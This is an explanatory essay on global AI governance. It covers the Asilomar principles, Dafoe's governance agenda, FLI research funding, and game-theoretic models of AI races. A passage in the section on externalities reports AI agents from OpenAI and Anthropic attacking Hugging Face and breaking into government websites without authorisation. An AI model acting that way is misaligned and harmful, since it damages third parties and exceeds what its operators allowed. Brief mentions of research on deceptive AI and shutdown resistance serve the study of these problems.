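# Global norms, policies and institutions for the beneficial development of advanced AI

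## What are the Asilomar principles, and what would it mean to apply them worldwide?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, company executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers agreed on them in January 2017 at a conference in Pacific Grove, California. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the conference. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded this non-profit in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The principles cover subjects from research funding to superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at all important tasks (Future of Life Institute, *Asilomar AI Principles*, 2017).

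The principles are not legally binding, and they do not establish a committee or agency to interpret them or check whether signatories follow them. A company can follow many of them alone, but others make sense only if rival companies or states hold back together. For those, a statement of aims is a small part of what is needed, because someone must also decide what counts as compliance and check who is complying.

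### The conference and the drafting

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, immediately after a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 participants, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Elon Musk. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who were then colleagues at OpenAI and now head competing companies, also attended. Participants spent half a day on each of economics, human-level AI and superintelligence. The last morning's session was on law, policy and ethics, and its title also mentioned international treaties.

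The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of the views in them, and merged those that overlapped. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list based on the answers. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the wording, added several principles and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one. A last survey then measured support for each version. At least 90 per cent of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

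A threshold that high favors wording that almost nobody has a reason to reject. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's account, calls most of the candidates "generic platitudes". It relays secondhand reports that people at some tables rolled their eyes at the exercise, while people at others nearly came to blows. People could also sign despite disagreeing with a principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed although he was bothered by the principle that advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that he read it as implying that superhuman AI was close, which he thought was a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

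The principles have 5,720 signatures, 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others, according to a proposed California resolution reprinted in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's announcement *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists endorsements from research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. But a research leader's signature does not commit the company, let alone a government. Most participants at the Asilomar conference were American or European. The blogger who described it on Slate Star Codex regretted that the group lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, who might help to defuse an arms race, and asked his readers for introductions.

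*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes an earlier meeting at the same conference grounds, in February 1975, where some 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, met to agree on safety conditions for their own work with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from one organism into another. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned those conditions into guidelines for the research it funded, which gave laboratories that wanted the money a reason to follow them. The AI principles had no such funder behind them, because the leading AI laboratories of 2017 got their money from private companies and donors.

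### What the principles cover

The principles fall into three groups. Principles 1 to 5, on research issues, cover the goal and funding of AI research, contact between researchers and policy-makers, and a culture of cooperation and trust. Principles 6 to 18, on ethics and values, are the largest and most varied group. They cover safety, explanations for failures, privacy, human control, the sharing of benefits, and weapons. Principles 19 to 23, on longer-term issues, cover AI far more advanced than the systems of 2017 and risks as severe as human extinction.

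A company could adopt many of these principles on its own. If it makes its systems secure, investigates why they fail and gives people access to their own data, it does some good even if its competitors do none of this. Six of the principles are harder to adopt alone, because what each party can do without putting itself at too great a disadvantage depends on what the others do.

Principle 5, on race avoidance, states that "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It is the only one of the six that names who should act. Slate Star Codex reports that the participants discussed why this is difficult. Suppose two teams are equally close to a very powerful system, and whoever finishes first gains a huge advantage. Each would like to spend months on testing but knows that the other could use those months to finish, so both will probably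 skip the tests, even if both signed the principle and meant it. To act otherwise, a team would need good evidence of what its rival is doing, and somebody would have to see the test records of both. The principle also assumes that the teams share a set of safety standards, but doesn't specify who would write them.

Under Principles 14 and 15, on shared benefit and shared prosperity, AI should help as many people as possible, and the wealth from it should reach all of humanity. Bengio linked this to safety because he expected less misuse of AI in a more equal world. A government can tax and redistribute wealth within its own country, but there is no international tax authority, so AI companies or the states that host them would have to pass money on to other countries. It is also unclear how much sharing would be enough. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who refused to sign the principles, argued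 in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) that subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs to AI could pass for compliance, even alongside enormous wealth for its owners.

The "windfall clause" is a more definite version of the same aim. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who also attended the 2017 conference, presents it in his slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. A company would promise in advance to distribute to all of humanity any profits above a very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year. The clause specifies who pays and when, and an accountant could check the amount. Somebody would still have to decide who receives the money and how it reaches them.

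Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided," but does not specify who should avoid it. Only states can run or stop such a race, and the people who voted at Asilomar did not vote on behalf of states. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the principles, said at the time that militaries were already in the race. In September 2026, nearly ten years later, ministers and UN officials meeting in New York were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding instrument on these weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting.

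The arms-race principle, number 18, is narrow too. Hibbard agreed with it but objected that AI races in economics and politics could also have consequences that most people would not want. The contest over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, falls outside principle 18 unless somebody builds the models into weapons. Principle 5 covers that contest, but it applies to teams, so a government that urges its companies to hurry breaches neither principle.

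Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and the improved system does the same again. It requires "strict safety and control measures" if this could rapidly increase the quality or number of systems. The developer would have to impose these measures and, as the principle is worded, would also judge whether they were strict. Outsiders are badly placed to help because they can't tell from outside a data centre whether one model is helping to build the next. Strict controls also slow the work down, which puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals have none.

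The common good principle, number 23, allows superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits "all humanity rather than one state or organization". A single state or organisation will probably build it, and will probably claim that the project benefits humanity. Applying the principle would therefore require an independent judge with the power to assess that claim and stop a project that failed. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, which has more than 106,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. This sets a clearer condition for allowing development, but still leaves open who would impose the ban and on whom.

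Only one of the 23 Asilomar principles provides for an outside examiner. Principle 8 requires that when an autonomous system takes part in a court's decision, there is an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. Principle 6 requires systems to be verifiably safe where feasible, but does not specify who would verify this.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented the principles as "aspirational goals" and material for discussion rather than as rules. Through them, people from competing companies learned that they wanted roughly the same things. Blue and Hogan object that an invited group of experts and industry figures writes voluntary principles, while the public and its regulators can only react. Hibbard argued that unless developers disclose the purpose and workings of their advanced systems, the public must rely on technology elites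 to follow the principles and resolve the ambiguities reasonably. His objection is harder to answer. It stands even if every signatory is sincere, because a sincere company still cannot prove its sincerity to a suspicious rival.

### AI governance, and the four steps from norm to institution

A year and a half after the conference, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) made this missing part the subject of a research field. Dafoe described the AI governance problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" that maximize the chance that people develop and use advanced AI for good ends. Advanced AI means highly capable, general-purpose systems, including ones more capable than any that exist. AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and also the field that studies them. Dafoe distinguishes it from AI safety, which deals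 with the technical questions of how to build the systems. Governance is about whether their builders have the incentives, time and support to build them for everyone's benefit.

The norms are meant to be global because the harm from advanced AI may cross borders. Dafoe treats the main risks of advanced AI as negative externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, as when a factory's smoke drifts into the next town. A company that releases an unsafe system collects the revenue, while part of the damage may fall on countries that have no say over the company, or on people not yet born.

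Dafoe lists four political solutions to problems of this kind, in order of increasing formality: norms, agreements or "soft law", treaties, and institutions. Each can involve two states, several, or all.

A norm is a shared understanding of which conduct is unacceptable and how others will respond to it. One example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, and a state that did would expect the rest of the world to turn against it. Norms can arise easily, without anyone's explicit consent, but Dafoe warns that they tend to be crude and are often inadequate or even misdirected. For example, AI companies might regard releasing an untested frontier model as unacceptable but still disagree about what counts as a test.

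Soft law puts the understanding in writing without making it legally binding. The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. States agree to such texts more readily because they give up little by doing so. Critics can then hold a government to specific words, but a government that ignores them suffers embarrassment at most. A declaration on AI could list the tests that a frontier model should pass before release, but any state could still let its companies skip them.

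A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it under international law. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, for example, forbids a host country to arrest another country's diplomats. Treaties can spell out what compliance and enforcement consist of, which is why Dafoe expects well-specified ones to be more effective. But they take far more cooperation to achieve, and they do not bind states that stay out. A treaty on AI testing would oblige governments to make the tests compulsory at home, but they would first have to agree on the tests.

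An international institution adds a permanent staff. Dafoe's example is the World Trade Organization, through which countries settle disputes over tariffs and subsidies. Such a body can rule on unclear cases, check compliance and prepare later negotiations, and some can authorise members to impose sanctions on a country that breaks the rules. An AI institution might decide whether a new kind of model needs a new kind of test, and send inspectors. But states have to accept rulings from an organisation they do not control, and Dafoe stresses that it would have to be designed with great care before powerful states felt safe with it.

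The Asilomar principles come before the first step on this scale. Private individuals wrote them, so they are not soft law between states. They are not yet norms in Dafoe's sense either, because a norm attaches a sanction to specific, observable actions, and "corner-cutting" or "the benefit of all humanity" is hard to observe. They do offer a direction in which norms could develop. Dafoe thinks international cooperation often grows from norms into weak treaties between a few states and then into institutions, though he gives no count of cases. He also expects cooperation to be more likely when the parties agree on what compliance means and can verify it quickly and publicly. In 2018 he judged AI to be at a disadvantage on both counts.

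### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

When the participants voted at Asilomar, nobody knew how to build the systems that the longer-term principles concerned. AI has since moved closer to such systems. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Principle 22 is also now relevant in practice. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models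 led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic made this estimate using its own models as raters, and under the wording of principle 22 it would also judge whether its controls on that work are strict enough.

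## What does a research agenda centred on computer science leave out?

The second Asilomar principle calls for funding to study how to keep AI beneficial, "including thorny questions in computer science, economics, law, ethics, and social studies". The Future of Life Institute promoted such research before the conference and funded more of it afterwards, but most of the research it asked for was in computer science. Its 2015 list of research priorities and its December 2017 call for grant applications show which questions got attention.

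### The 2015 research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists short-term and long-term priorities for research. The list grew out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI and became the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. The paper describes the research as necessarily interdisciplinary, because it involves society as well as AI.

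Much of the agenda's short-term half is social science. The economic questions include which jobs machines will take over first, whether a basic income would help, and whether GDP would still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy. The legal questions include liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, car makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than receive thanks. Russell and colleagues also ask whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. They suggest comparing policies by criteria such as whether outsiders can verify compliance, whether the policy is enforceable, and whether it can adapt as circumstances change.

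The rest of the short-term half covers four technical areas. Verification here means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, not checking that a company or state keeps a promise. Validity is about whether the specification was the right one. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could meet its specification perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Security keeps intruders from manipulating a system, and control lets people correct it once it is running.

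The long-term half is about AI that learns as broadly as humans do and outperforms them at most cognitive tasks. It covers only four of the earlier topics (verification, validity, security and control) and drops economics and law. Its questions include how to study systems that rewrite themselves, how to design "containers" for systems that might misbehave, and how to build a machine that does not resist being switched off.

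Russell and colleagues present the long-term research as an addition to the short-term research, so a reader could apply the short-term economic and legal questions to it. But those questions are mostly about driverless cars, job losses, privacy and weapons. None is specifically about who should decide whether to build a system that outperforms humans, or what happens when several companies try at once. The broadest question, about which policies are worth studying and how governments might enact them, could cover these issues, but the long-term half of the agenda does not discuss it.

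### The 2018 grants

The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) offered funding for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks. The organisers expected "very roughly" 70 per cent of the money to go to computer science and closely related technical fields, and the other 30 per cent to economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach. They said the final split would depend on the number and quality of the applications.

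The Future of Life Institute's *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) lists 17 sample topics to guide applicants. Most of them concern one AI system and the people who supervise it. Examples include how a system can learn what a person wants from a small amount of feedback, and how interpretability tools, which help researchers understand a system's inner workings, could reveal that it is deceiving its supervisors. One topic, on combining the values of different people, is partly a social question. Only the last, on race dynamics, concerns relations between the organisations or nations that build AI. It covers modelling how a race might unfold and whether there is a stable way to stop one.

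The topics were narrow because the organisers had asked technical AI safety researchers for suggestions, and many of the topics came from two technical agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Agent Foundations*. For further ideas, the call referred applicants to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape*, a map of "technical research threads".

The grants were somewhat broader. Two of the ten projects in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* concerned relations between developers. One was Dafoe's governance programme, whose abstract argues that safe AGI "will require institutions that do not yet exist" and that very little academic work had gone into designing them. The programme was to study Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify agreements on AI, and the properties of AI that might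 shape how states govern it. The other project used evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population, to work out which rewards and penalties would make racing developers comply with safety rules.

The topic list mostly left out the relations between those who build AI, those who own it and those who live with the results. This is a gap in subject matter, and the split between disciplines is a poor guide to it. Another of the ten grants paid for a guide to utility functions, the formulas economists use to represent preferences, but the guide applies this economics to the possible goals of a superintelligent machine. The race project used computer models to study the behaviour of people and firms.

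### Why safe methods are not enough

The sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" appears in both the 2015 priorities and the 2018 call. The meaning of "we" is fairly clear for one engineer with one machine, but much less clear for rival companies and states, or for people in countries that build no advanced AI.

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to make an advanced system reliably accept correction, and publishes it. The method protects people only from the systems whose developers use it. Those developers need to know about it and have the money and time to apply it, and someone in each company needs the authority to delay a release until it works. In a race, such delays put a developer at a disadvantage, as the participants at Asilomar recognised. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) add in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that racing developers would invest less in safety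 research and have less opportunity to use methods that need extra computing power or make the system perform worse. This last effect is a problem even if the safety research has fully succeeded.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a dispute over the same point. The researcher Eric Drexler argued that developers could build very capable AI as a collection of specialised tools, rather than as agents that plan and pursue goals of their own, and that this might avoid some of the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the pseudonymous writer Gwern worried that the incentives to give such tools more general abilities would be too strong. The review adds that even if a safe tool is possible in theory, people may be unable to resist building an agent, especially when several organisations are competing.

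Technical knowledge also does little good when a company prefers not to use it. Dafoe compares aligning AI with human values to aligning companies with the public interest, and mentions Volkswagen, which deceived regulators about its cars' emissions. Volkswagen had many informed employees with common sense, and its regulators were of comparable intelligence, but they did not prevent the fraud.

A safe system can also serve a harmful owner. Dictators have needed soldiers who were willing to fire on a crowd, and sometimes those soldiers refused. Dafoe points out that autonomous weapons could remove this check. Better methods of control would make the danger worse, because they would help a dictator build weapons that always do what he wants. Of Dafoe's four sources of catastrophic risk, only one involves AI whose values differ from those of humans. The other three, which could happen even if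 AI works exactly as its owners intend, are lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, and competition so fierce that everyone gradually sacrifices what they value to keep up.

Dafoe also distinguishes accident risks, which come from a particular system behaving in undesired ways, from systemic risks, which come from many parties competing and cooperating. For example, AI might shift the military balance between nuclear powers so quickly that they stumble into a war before they have adjusted. This could happen even if no system malfunctioned and nobody misused one, so inspecting each system separately could easily miss the danger.

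### Beneficial to whom?

Russell and colleagues admit that formal methods are limited here. An engineer can prove that a system satisfies a requirement, but can't prove that the requirement is beneficial, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial". They regard the choice of good behaviour as an ethical question that depends partly on what engineers can achieve. The grant topic on combining values includes the question of whether there is a minimal set of values that almost everyone in a group would accept. An algorithm might find such a set, but someone would first have to decide who belongs to the group.

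Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change whatever priorities a person already holds, which lets them avoid choosing one morality. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns a direction to every point in a space. Suppose someone currently gives economic equality a weight of *X*. Under the circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would create, the appropriate weight becomes *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). The function might add a fixed amount, in which case socialists and libertarians should both care more about equality than they do now, though they would still disagree about how much it matters.

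From this they derive desirable features of policy, under four headings. Efficiency concerns the total benefit available, including the avoidance of AI disasters and coordination failures. Allocation concerns who gets what. Population covers the creation and treatment of digital minds, if any turn out to be sentient. Process concerns how people make the decisions, which would require wisdom about unfamiliar questions and a good understanding of the technology.

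The reasoning under the allocation heading is the most concrete. Everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence would bear some of the risk, so Bostrom and colleagues argue that everyone should receive some share of the benefit as compensation. They also argue that a little generosity would be enough in a very rich world, where giving a small percentage instead of nothing would matter far more than giving a large percentage instead of a small one. An income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth would take 5 per cent of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, which is about six doublings.

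Under its population heading, the paper describes a problem for democracy. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, a group could win elections by making more copies. A society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies. Making the machines more reliable would not settle which of these to accept.

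These desiderata are only directions, and Bostrom and colleagues say that concrete policies will need further work. They also leave open the most contentious choice about coordination. One way to prevent a catastrophic failure would be to strengthen global governance and norms of cooperation. Another would be to let a single actor gain a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. Governments that agree on the aim could still find each other's preferred route intolerable.

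### Are the right institutions enough?

Dafoe divides the work needed to make AI beneficial into two non-overlapping categories, AI safety and AI governance. He puts great weight on governance, writing that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing adequately with the risks of advanced AI. Without them, coming through safely may take "a technical miracle".

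Whether institutions are necessary depends partly on how hard it is to make AI safe. Dafoe sets out a range of views, the easiest being that developers can reliably prevent catastrophes for 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of a system, or $10 million to $100 million for a $1 billion system. On the medium view, safety costs 10 to 100 per cent as much as the system, and on the hard view it costs more than the system itself. If the easy view is right, many companies might pay for safety voluntarily, just as builders pay to make bridges that stay up. Dafoe concedes that the world might then not need radical new institutions.

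This is the best argument for putting computer science first, since each method that becomes cheaper and more reliable leaves less for governments to enforce. But Dafoe adds a second condition besides low cost, that small advantages in performance must not be worth very much. If the company that finishes a month earlier takes most of the market, a competitor could lose that market by running an inexpensive test that lasts a month. Cheap safety methods would also not remove the risks of totalitarianism and war, which do not depend on a malfunction. The case that institutions are necessary to address those risks remains strong whatever the engineers achieve.

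The claim that the right institutions would be sufficient is harder to defend. Institutions can fund safety research and enforce the use of known methods, but they cannot guarantee that researchers will find a method that works. If the hard view is right, the institutions would have to be able to stop development until someone finds one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an international halt for this reason and think the necessary research could take decades, but they also list "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. The claim also risks being circular, because after any disaster its defenders could say that the institutions had not been the right ones. Dafoe offers it as a plausible conjecture, based on the general point that harms to outsiders call for collective action. It is most convincing if "sufficient" means sufficient together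 with technical progress.

### How much can computer scientists contribute?

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 priorities named verifiability and enforceability as criteria for policies three years before Dafoe's agenda. Everitt and colleagues compared research agendas from several organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and concluded that only the Future of Life Institute's was broad enough to cover the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI. It was also reasonable for technical researchers to concentrate on what they knew. Still, the 2015 priorities mention the verifiability of a policy in a single line, while the verification of software gets several paragraphs and a long list of references.

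Some experts also doubted that outside rules were the best way to influence developers. Everitt and colleagues report Seth Baum's argument that regulation can backfire by making AI researchers look for ways around it. Baum, a risk researcher, preferred measures that make researchers want to build safe AI, such as conferences that promote it and cooperation with customers who need it, like car manufacturers. His argument is about which kind of governance works, since a shared expectation among researchers is a norm. It is more persuasive about the motives of individuals than about the behaviour of a company whose rival is about to overtake it.

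Governance also needs computer science, because lawyers and diplomats cannot answer some of its questions alone. Technical AI governance is the development of technical analysis and tools that help people make, apply and enforce rules for AI. For example, a rule might limit very large training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute (computing power) to create a model. To set the limit, officials need to know how much compute the most capable models require and how quickly better algorithms are reducing that amount. To apply it, they need to know where the specialised chips are and what their owners are using them for.

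Barnett and Scher list many problems of this type. They ask how governments could monitor the compute they know about, and which chips they would still have to watch after a halt. They also ask how developers could protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. They name *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) and a survey of global governance strategies as the closest earlier work.

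Dafoe raised a similar question in 2018. If developers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities, outsiders might be able to inspect the objectives without learning how to build a rival system. Research on this would count as both safety and governance work, so the two categories overlap more than he suggested. But better monitoring tools are only useful if someone has the authority to act on what they find. Even if a chip can report how its owner is using it, someone must still decide who receives the report and what they may do if it reveals a forbidden training run.

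### Later reviews and agendas

In 2018, Everitt and colleagues devoted a short section to policy and remarked that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist. Governments did have policies on AI in general, which typically combined financial incentives for research and industry with early work on ethical and legal issues.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, later reviewed 383 papers on AI safety. They searched two large academic databases in November 2023, added influential papers that the search had missed, and read through the results to select the 383. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual cases in the data, and others included hostile inputs, poor monitoring and badly specified goals. None of the eight is about relations between AI developers. The most common methods were algorithms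 that researchers had built and tested.

These figures do not measure governance's share of all research on AI risks. The search required words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI algorithms. That rule would probably have excluded a study of arms treaties. They aimed to show that AI safety covers much more than the risk of human extinction, and their evidence for that is good. But most of the variety they found is within engineering, and they list how to integrate social, ethical and political considerations into technical safety research as an open question.

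MIRI, whose early work was mainly technical, has moved further. It wrote *Agent Foundations*, one of the two sources of the 2018 grant topics, but in mid-2023 it began to shift towards policy and communications. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher of its Technical Governance Team published an agenda of about 400 research questions, most of them arranged by how the world might respond politically to advanced AI. In one scenario, countries build the means to halt dangerous development and eventually use them. In another, the US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. Governments might also continue to regulate companies lightly, or slow each other down through threats of sabotage.

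For each scenario, Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse, of war, and of a bad regime becoming permanent. They rate loss of control as a high risk under a US national project and a low one under a halt. They rate war as a high risk under both a national project and threats of sabotage, and a permanent bad regime as a medium risk even under a halt. These are their own judgements, and they favour a halt, but their ratings take into account who controls the technology and how rivals respond, which the long-term half of the 2015 priorities did not consider. Their agenda lists work still to be done, and they expect to make progress on only a small part of it themselves.

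## Why can one company or one country not do it alone?

If one company or country adopts the Asilomar principles and waits for others to follow, rivals that ignore the principles may overtake it. Economists call this a collective-action problem because everyone would be better off if all held back, but each party has a reason not to.

### Costs at home, harm abroad

In an invented example, five countries of equal size each host one AI company. A country that made testing compulsory would lose 10 units through delayed benefits and prevent 30 units of expected harm, spread evenly over all five countries. Only 6 of those 30 units would have fallen at home, so a government that counts only its own citizens will not require the tests. If all five governments required them, each country would lose 10 units and avoid 30, for a gain of 20. But each could still do better by dropping out, because it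 would recover the 10 units and suffer only 6 units of extra harm, which would raise its gain to 24.

When AI developed in one country harms another, that harm is an externality, and small examples already exist. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into government websites in the United States and Australia, according to a Euronews report cited in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). An Australian law on AI testing would not have bound a laboratory in San Francisco.

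A country that regulates alone may also lose the activity it wanted to regulate. A developer could train its next model in a country with laxer rules and sell access to it over the internet. The first country would lose jobs and tax revenue, and its citizens would still face the same risk. This threat is easy to exaggerate, since large data centres take a long time to build and staff may not want to move. A country with a big market can also apply its rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. But rules about sales do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, for example to help build its next one.

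### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

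A team gets a utility of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected utility from racing. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It is content to lose when

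*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the second team to race is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that level is only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows safety of 0.5. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with safety of just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to it, whereas standing aside would be worth 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so it would race.

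The leader in this example may be very cautious, but its safety is still limited by how close the second team is and how much that team would mind losing. "Race dynamics" refers to this pressure to give up safety when being ahead is very valuable.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assume that capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, with equal probability. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and corner-cutting less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1:

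| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a reckless winner is possible only if all the teams are weak. When every team's capability is public, even a very capable leader will cut corners on safety if a rival is close behind. But making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own if enmity between teams is low and capability matters little.

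Extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public or nobody knows them. When each team knows only its own capabilities, extra teams increase the danger if skill matters little but reduce it if skill matters a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust between nations.

The finding about information concerns knowledge of teams' capabilities when they cannot make agreements, so it is not an argument against inspections. Under an agreement, teams also need to know whether the others are taking the promised precautions. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

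The model has other limits. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity, that the race has a single finish and that only the winner's precautions matter, and it leaves out government. A reader in the online discussion *ai arms race* suggested adding a government and pointed out that precautions might make a system work better, so they would slow teams down less than the model assumes. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts of real disasters. The result that a small lead over a hostile rival adds little safety seems more reliable, because it depends only on the rival being able and willing to overtake.

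### Two games that look alike

The same problem appears in a simpler form when two companies each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows what one company gets, and the other faces the same choices.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This company holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This company races** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. If the rival complies with probability *p*, restraint gives an average of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above 2/3. Two companies that both want to be careful could therefore both race if each thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the other will comply.

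If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, racing has an expected value of 2 + 3*p* and restraint has 4*p*. Racing is better for every possible *p*, even when a company is certain of its rival's restraint. Both would still prefer joint restraint, worth 4 to each, to a joint race, worth 2 to each, but they can't achieve it by trusting each other more.

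Inspections could solve the first problem by giving each side evidence about the other. The second problem also requires someone to change the payoffs. For example, a fine of 1.5 for racing would lower the 5 to 3.5 and the 2 to 0.5. Restraint would then be the better choice whenever the probability that the rival complies is above one half. A government can impose such a fine on companies within its reach, but there is no comparable authority above governments.

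*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and each corresponds to a number in this example. High trust raises *p*. A larger shared benefit from cooperation raises the 4, and lower exposure to a rival that cheats raises the 0. A smaller advantage from cheating lowers the 3 or the 5. A larger shared loss if everyone races lowers the 2. If joint racing were worth 1 instead of 2 in the assurance game, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one half. Convincing companies that a race would be bad for all of them can therefore make restraint worthwhile at a lower level of trust.

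Which game AI resembles depends largely on the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, believed that many AI companies would prefer levels of risk closer to what is best for society, which points towards an assurance game. But they also say that a company that moves first can gain customers who find it hard to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. A latecomer, though, can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that coming later is often better. Askell and colleagues do not predict which effect will dominate in AI. They describe their analysis as covering more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

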